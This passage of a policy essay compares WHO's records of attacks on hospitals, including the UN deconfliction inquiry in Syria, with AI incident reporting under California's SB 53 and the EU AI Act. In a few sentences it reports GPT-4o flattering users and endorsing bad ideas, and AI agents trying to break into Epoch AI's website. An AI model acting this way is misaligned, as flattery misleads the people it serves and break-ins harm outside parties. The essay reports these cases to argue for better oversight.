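WHO also has good arguments on its side. The organisations that collect these reports do not employ criminal investigators, as Haar and Sirkin acknowledge, and the explosion at al-Ahli hospital showed how long a dispute over responsibility can last. If WHO made a wrong accusation, it could lose its access to a country, and governments would have an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the data.

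Haar and Sirkin therefore propose that WHO name a perpetrator only when it is obvious who was responsible or another UN body has already named them. For example, if only one side in a war has aircraft, WHO could attribute an air strike to that side. WHO would still withhold the name if publishing it would put people in danger. It could also share what it knows about perpetrators in confidence with the UN's human rights office, which does investigate abuses.

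This is a sensible compromise, though the aircraft test would often fail. Both Syrian and Russian planes bombed north-west Syria, so an air strike there could have come from either.

A database that names alleged perpetrators should also show who made the allegation. An accusation by an opposing side's defence ministry is much weaker evidence than a hospital director's account of soldiers in a particular uniform, but a spreadsheet could list the same name for both.

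### Hospital coordinates in north-west Syria

In 2014 the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) set up a "deconfliction" system in Syria to help armies avoid hitting humanitarian sites by mistake. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces much of the published summary of a UN inquiry into attacks on sites in the system.

Aid organisations could volunteer the coordinates of their hospitals and other buildings to OCHA, which forwarded them unchecked to the American-led military coalition, Turkey and Russia. OCHA expected Russia to inform its ally, the Syrian government.

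Many listed sites came under attack anyway. In July 2019, ten countries formally asked the Secretary-General why the UN had not investigated 14 of these attacks, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry*. He appointed a Board of Inquiry to examine seven incidents at listed or UN-supported sites. UN News (2020) describes a 185-page report, and the UN released a summary of it in April 2020. Hamza's extracts cover four of the incidents, all from 2019.

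| Site | Who received the coordinates | What happened | Likely attacker, according to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | Russia, January 2019 | An explosion about 15 metres away on 3 May forced it to close | Syrian government (highly probable) |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | Russia, March 2018 | Damaged in May during an offensive | Syrian government and its allies (plausible) |
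| Ariha child protection centre | Russia, September 2018 | One strike landed 50 metres away on 27 July, and another two or three metres away the next day | Syrian government and/or its allies (highly probable) |
| Nayrab refugee camp | The American-led coalition and Turkey, April 2018 | Projectiles killed 11 people on 14 May | Armed opposition groups (probable) |

The Board found that the coordinates for the first three sites were accurate, and Russia had received them months before the attacks. The list failed to protect these buildings, and it is unclear whether it helped the attackers find them. The Board could not determine whether Russia had passed the coordinates to the Syrian government, and the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre criticises the Board for never asking whether anyone had used them for targeting.

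The Centre believes there is strong evidence that somebody did. It cites Hamza al-Khatib, a doctor who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo in 2016. He refused to give the UN his hospital's coordinates and thinks that is why it survived the bombing. One hospital's survival cannot show whether it would have been destroyed had he shared them. The clinic in Rakaya stood in the middle of a village, where the Syrian air force could have found it without the UN's list. A better test would compare attacks on listed and unlisted hospitals of similar size in the same area.

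The refugee camp was different because OCHA did not send its coordinates to Russia, and the Board saw no sign that the armed groups in the area had received them. The likely attackers therefore probably never had the information meant to help them avoid the camp.

The Board concluded that OCHA should notify every party directly, including the Syrian government, unless the organisation running a site objected, and should require each party to acknowledge receipt so that nobody could later claim ignorance. The Centre thought it reckless to send more coordinates to the government that had probably bombed the sites. In July 2019, Syria had told the UN that terrorists had taken over every health facility in Idlib province and that none of the facilities still had legal protection. The Board found no evidence that this was true of the Rakaya clinic. But a government that says this openly is unlikely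 to spare a hospital because it appears on a UN list, so the organisations' right to object is the most important part of the Board's recommendation.

The inquiry also shows how reluctant the UN can be to name a powerful state. According to Al Arabiya's *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks* (2020), the Secretary-General stressed that the Board was not conducting a criminal investigation. The summary refers to the Syrian government "and/or its allies". In October 2019, The New York Times had already concluded that Russia bombed four hospitals in 12 hours that May, after comparing the records of Syrian plane spotters with intercepted radio messages from Russian pilots.

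The Syrian case supports WHO's secrecy less strongly than it first appears to. OCHA gave the locations of working hospitals to the armed forces involved before an attack. The SSA records hospitals after an attack, and soldiers who shelled a hospital last week already know where it is. Publishing its location could still do harm if it showed that the hospital had reopened or moved, or if only a few people could have reported the attack. An officer who knows the area can judge these risks case by case, so WHO does not need to withhold every location in every country.

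### Giving different people different amounts of detail

Haar and Sirkin recommend tiered access, in which trusted partners see more than the public does. For an attack on a rural clinic, the public entry might give the district and the week. Nearby aid agencies could learn the clinic's name and which road the gunmen used. A war crimes investigator could receive the witness's contact details, if the witness agreed. WHO already has the beginnings of such a system, since other UN bodies may be able to get the information behind its public dashboard by formal request.

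They also suggest using more sources for each event and removing identifying details, so that an entry does not point to one person. If a nurse, a driver and a local charity all describe the same attack, publishing an account of it is much less dangerous for the nurse.

Tiers require somebody to decide who is trustworthy, and they may again leave out small local groups. The Syrian list was never public, but its recipients included Russia, which was bombing the area. One untrustworthy member makes a tier unsafe, so the people who supply the information should know who belongs to it and be able to exclude a recipient. OCHA later offered aid organisations this choice.

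### Ten years after Resolution 2286

Insecurity Insight's *A new data platform* (2026) counts more than 18,000 attacks on health care since the start of 2016, the year in which the UN Security Council condemned such attacks in Resolution 2286. They killed over 3,800 health workers. (An Insecurity Insight report cited by Médecins du Monde (2026) gives "more than 17,000", which may simply reflect an earlier cut-off date.)

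Almost nobody involved calls the resolution a success. Euronews (2026) quotes a joint statement by humanitarian organisations that called the anniversary "a failure". In the National Academy of Medicine's *10 Years After UN Resolution 2286*, Leonard Rubenstein, who helped found the coalition, says the resolution "has made no difference at all".

The counts alone do not prove this. Insecurity Insight recorded 470 incidents in 2016 and 3,920 in 2024, but Parada and colleagues note that it improved its searches after 2017. WHO's figures have a similar problem because, according to Swissinfo, its data for the first few years was sparse.

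Researchers at the London School of Economics had raised this objection years earlier. According to the ICRC's *Making better use of data on attacks against health care*, they found that claims of worsening violence lacked robust evidence and warned that people could misuse the data by taking it out of context.

Some of the increase is surely real, since the wars in Sudan and Gaza and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine all began after 2016. But even a perfect count could not measure the resolution's effect, because nobody knows how many hospitals armies would have hit without it.

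Governments' actions after they voted for the resolution are better evidence, because this evidence doesn't depend on how well anyone counts attacks. *Talk Is Cheap*, an essay on the resolution's first years, finds that governments mostly made speeches and new declarations. When UN staff asked an informal group of the resolution's supporters in 2018 what they had done to carry it out, only one country replied. A later survey of all 193 member states received 14 responses. In August 2016 the Secretary-General delivered recommendations that the Security Council had requested, but the Council had still not discussed them when the essay was written.

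The Council can impose sanctions on individuals, and its sanctions rules for five countries, including Mali and South Sudan, already list attacks on hospitals as grounds for doing so. It can also set up inquiries or refer a war to the International Criminal Court, as it did with Darfur in 2005. *Talk Is Cheap* blames politics for the Council's failure to use these powers. In 2016 the president of Médecins Sans Frontières told the Council that four of its five permanent members were implicated in attacks on health care in Syria and Yemen. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, so the Council was unlikely to punish conduct that most of them were accused of.

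A few armies did make changes, such as considering the locations of medical facilities when planning their positions, though the resolution may not have been the reason. Four armed groups also signed a commitment to protect health care and agreed to let the NGO Geneva Call check whether they kept it. *Talk Is Cheap* points out that states have accepted much less scrutiny.

### What data can do without enforcement

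Good records can still help people who have no power over the attackers. If reports show that gunmen are stopping ambulances on one road, a hospital can send them by another. If the attacks follow the front line, an aid agency can move its medical stores before the fighting arrives. In Colombia, the health ministry's reporting system has helped officials coordinate protection. Donors can also use records to see which clinics need repairs, and investigators can use them to decide which attacks to look at more closely. Haar and Sirkin compare the data to leads in a criminal case, because an entry rarely proves who gave an order.

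Roborgh's *Missing the (Data) Point?* (2020), a study of monitoring in Syria, observes that better information about attacks has not necessarily changed conditions on the ground. Rubenstein thinks impunity is a large part of the reason, since attackers who face no consequences have no incentive to stop. He suggests pressing governments to stop selling arms to the perpetrators of atrocities. Amon and Haar want willing states to form an alliance to coordinate diplomatic pressure, and want the International Criminal Court to prioritize attacks on health care.

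*Talk Is Cheap* says that further UN reports are unlikely to help much without the Council's support. It recommends that diplomats tie future resolutions to procedures that already have consequences, such as the UN's list of parties that commit grave violations against children. Governments can resist these procedures too, as the removal of the Saudi-led coalition from that list showed.

The same distinction applies to AI, although the prospects for enforcement are better because developers are companies subject to courts and regulators, whose decisions they cannot veto. Whether those bodies act will depend partly on what they learn, and the public can judge their performance only if they publish enough information.

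### What the public will see under the AI laws

The AI Incident Database publishes most of its records, because most of them come from public sources. Anyone who doubts an entry can read the articles it is based on.

California's law allows far less to be published. SB 53 exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, so the public has no right to see them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that describes the incidents in aggregate, without names. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials can pass individual developers' reports to other parts of government.

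If developers report five incidents in a year, the public may learn from California's totals that there were five, but not whether five companies had one each or one company had them all. WHO at least gives every attack its own entry with a date, a country and a type. Researchers could not match California's totals with entries in any other database, so they could not tell which incidents were already public.

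New York's law requires a new office in its Department of Financial Services to issue annual reports. Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Act does not require them to publish the incident reports they receive.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report may describe a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. But California's motor vehicle department already publishes each collision report from companies that test self-driving cars, with the company's name. The companies keep reporting because the law requires it. The comparison is limited, since a crash on a public street is much harder to hide than an incident inside a laboratory, but it weakens the argument that companies will report only if the state keeps their names secret. That argument applies much better to voluntary reports.

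California could publish one entry for each incident, with the date, the type of failure, the harm and the developer's name. If the company had not yet fixed the flaw, the state could delay the entry until it did, but for no more than perhaps six months, so that a slow repair could not keep the incident unpublished indefinitely.

### Naming companies and withholding dangerous details

An AI incident often involves several companies. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic tool that a small firm built on a large developer's model. If the tool starts to miss tumours, naming only the large developer in an entry may put the blame on the wrong company, because the fault could lie in the small firm's software or in how the hospital used it. But if the entry leaves out the model, any other hospitals with tools built on it would not know to check them.

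The entry should therefore name all three organisations and state what each did, without implying that each was at fault. It should also give the model's version, because an update can introduce or remove a fault. Where the evidence does not identify the model, editors should leave the name blank instead of guessing. Epoch AI rightly did this when it could not confirm whose agents had tried to break into its website. Editors rarely have a good reason to name victims or junior employees.

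Publishing some details would help people repeat the harm. If a chatbot gave somebody instructions for making a nerve agent, the public needs to know which chatbot it was, when it happened and whether the company has fixed the fault, but not the instructions or the prompts used to get them.

Security researchers, who have long dealt with a similar problem, usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives companies 90 days to produce a fix. AI incident databases could do the same for faults that a company can repair. This is easier for AI than for health care in war, because a description of a repaired fault is usually harmless, while a hospital's location stays sensitive for as long as the fighting lasts.

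Two kinds of detail need longer protection. A recipe for a nerve agent stays dangerous whatever happens to the chatbot. A method for defeating a model's safeguards may also work for years if the developer has released the model's weights, because people can keep using old copies that updates won't reach.

Tiered access could reduce the drawbacks of these limits. Regulators would see the full report, approved researchers would see enough to reproduce the fault, and everyone else would see the public entry. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms through a national regulator. As in Syria, the choice of members matters. A rival developer might have the expertise to study a fault but would also have a commercial reason to exploit what it learned.

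### From a report to a repair

The clearest recent example of an incident report leading to a repair comes from Austin, Texas. In autumn 2025 the city's school district found that Waymo's driverless cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Cameras on the buses had recorded 19 cases by late November. The federal road safety regulator was already investigating after a similar case in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. The district then reported further violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation.

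This worked better than most incident reporting. The district had video of each case, so nobody had to argue about whether the car had stopped. The regulator could order a recall, which gave Waymo a strong reason to issue one voluntarily. The district also kept recording after the update, so people quickly found out that it had not solved the problem, whereas a database that had closed the case in December would have recorded the repair as successful.

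Companies sometimes correct a fault without a regulator's involvement. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed obviously bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that its tests before release had not specifically looked for this behaviour, and promised to add tests that did. The complaints spread mainly on social media, and anyone could quickly reproduce the fault. OpenAI would probably not have responded so fast to a harm that was rare or hard to see.

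It is much harder to find a documented case of a company changing its product because of an entry in an AI incident database. The databases may have influenced engineers who never said so publicly. But the databases mostly record what the press has already reported, so the company has usually heard about the problem by the time an entry appears. The public also cannot yet tell whether reports under SB 53 have led to repairs, because the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

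Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider not only to report a serious incident but also to investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable because a quick fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. But none of these requirements will apply before December 2027, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems have been postponed.

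Several proposals, including those of Dixon and Frase and of METR, would have independent investigators examine incidents. The NTSB is the usual example. It cannot enforce its recommendations, but when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires a written reply within 90 days. The board also publishes whether recipients have acted on each recommendation. Similarly, in England and Wales, a coroner who thinks a person or organisation could prevent future deaths must write to them, and they have 56 days to explain what they will do or why they will do nothing.

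A duty to reply is weaker than a power to punish, since a company could reply and change nothing. But the public would still learn more from the reply than from an annual total. For example, an investigator could recommend that a developer stop giving its agents impossible tasks in security tests. The developer would then have to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal under its own name. If a similar break-in followed, a court or regulator would have a dated record of the warning and the reply.

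AI incident databases could track repairs without waiting for such a law. Each entry could record what the company said it had changed, whether anyone outside the company had tested the change, and the date of the last check. If the product is on public sale, outsiders can often test the change by giving the new version the same requests that caused the original failure. They should run each request many times, because a chatbot may answer safely on the first attempt and fail on the twentieth.
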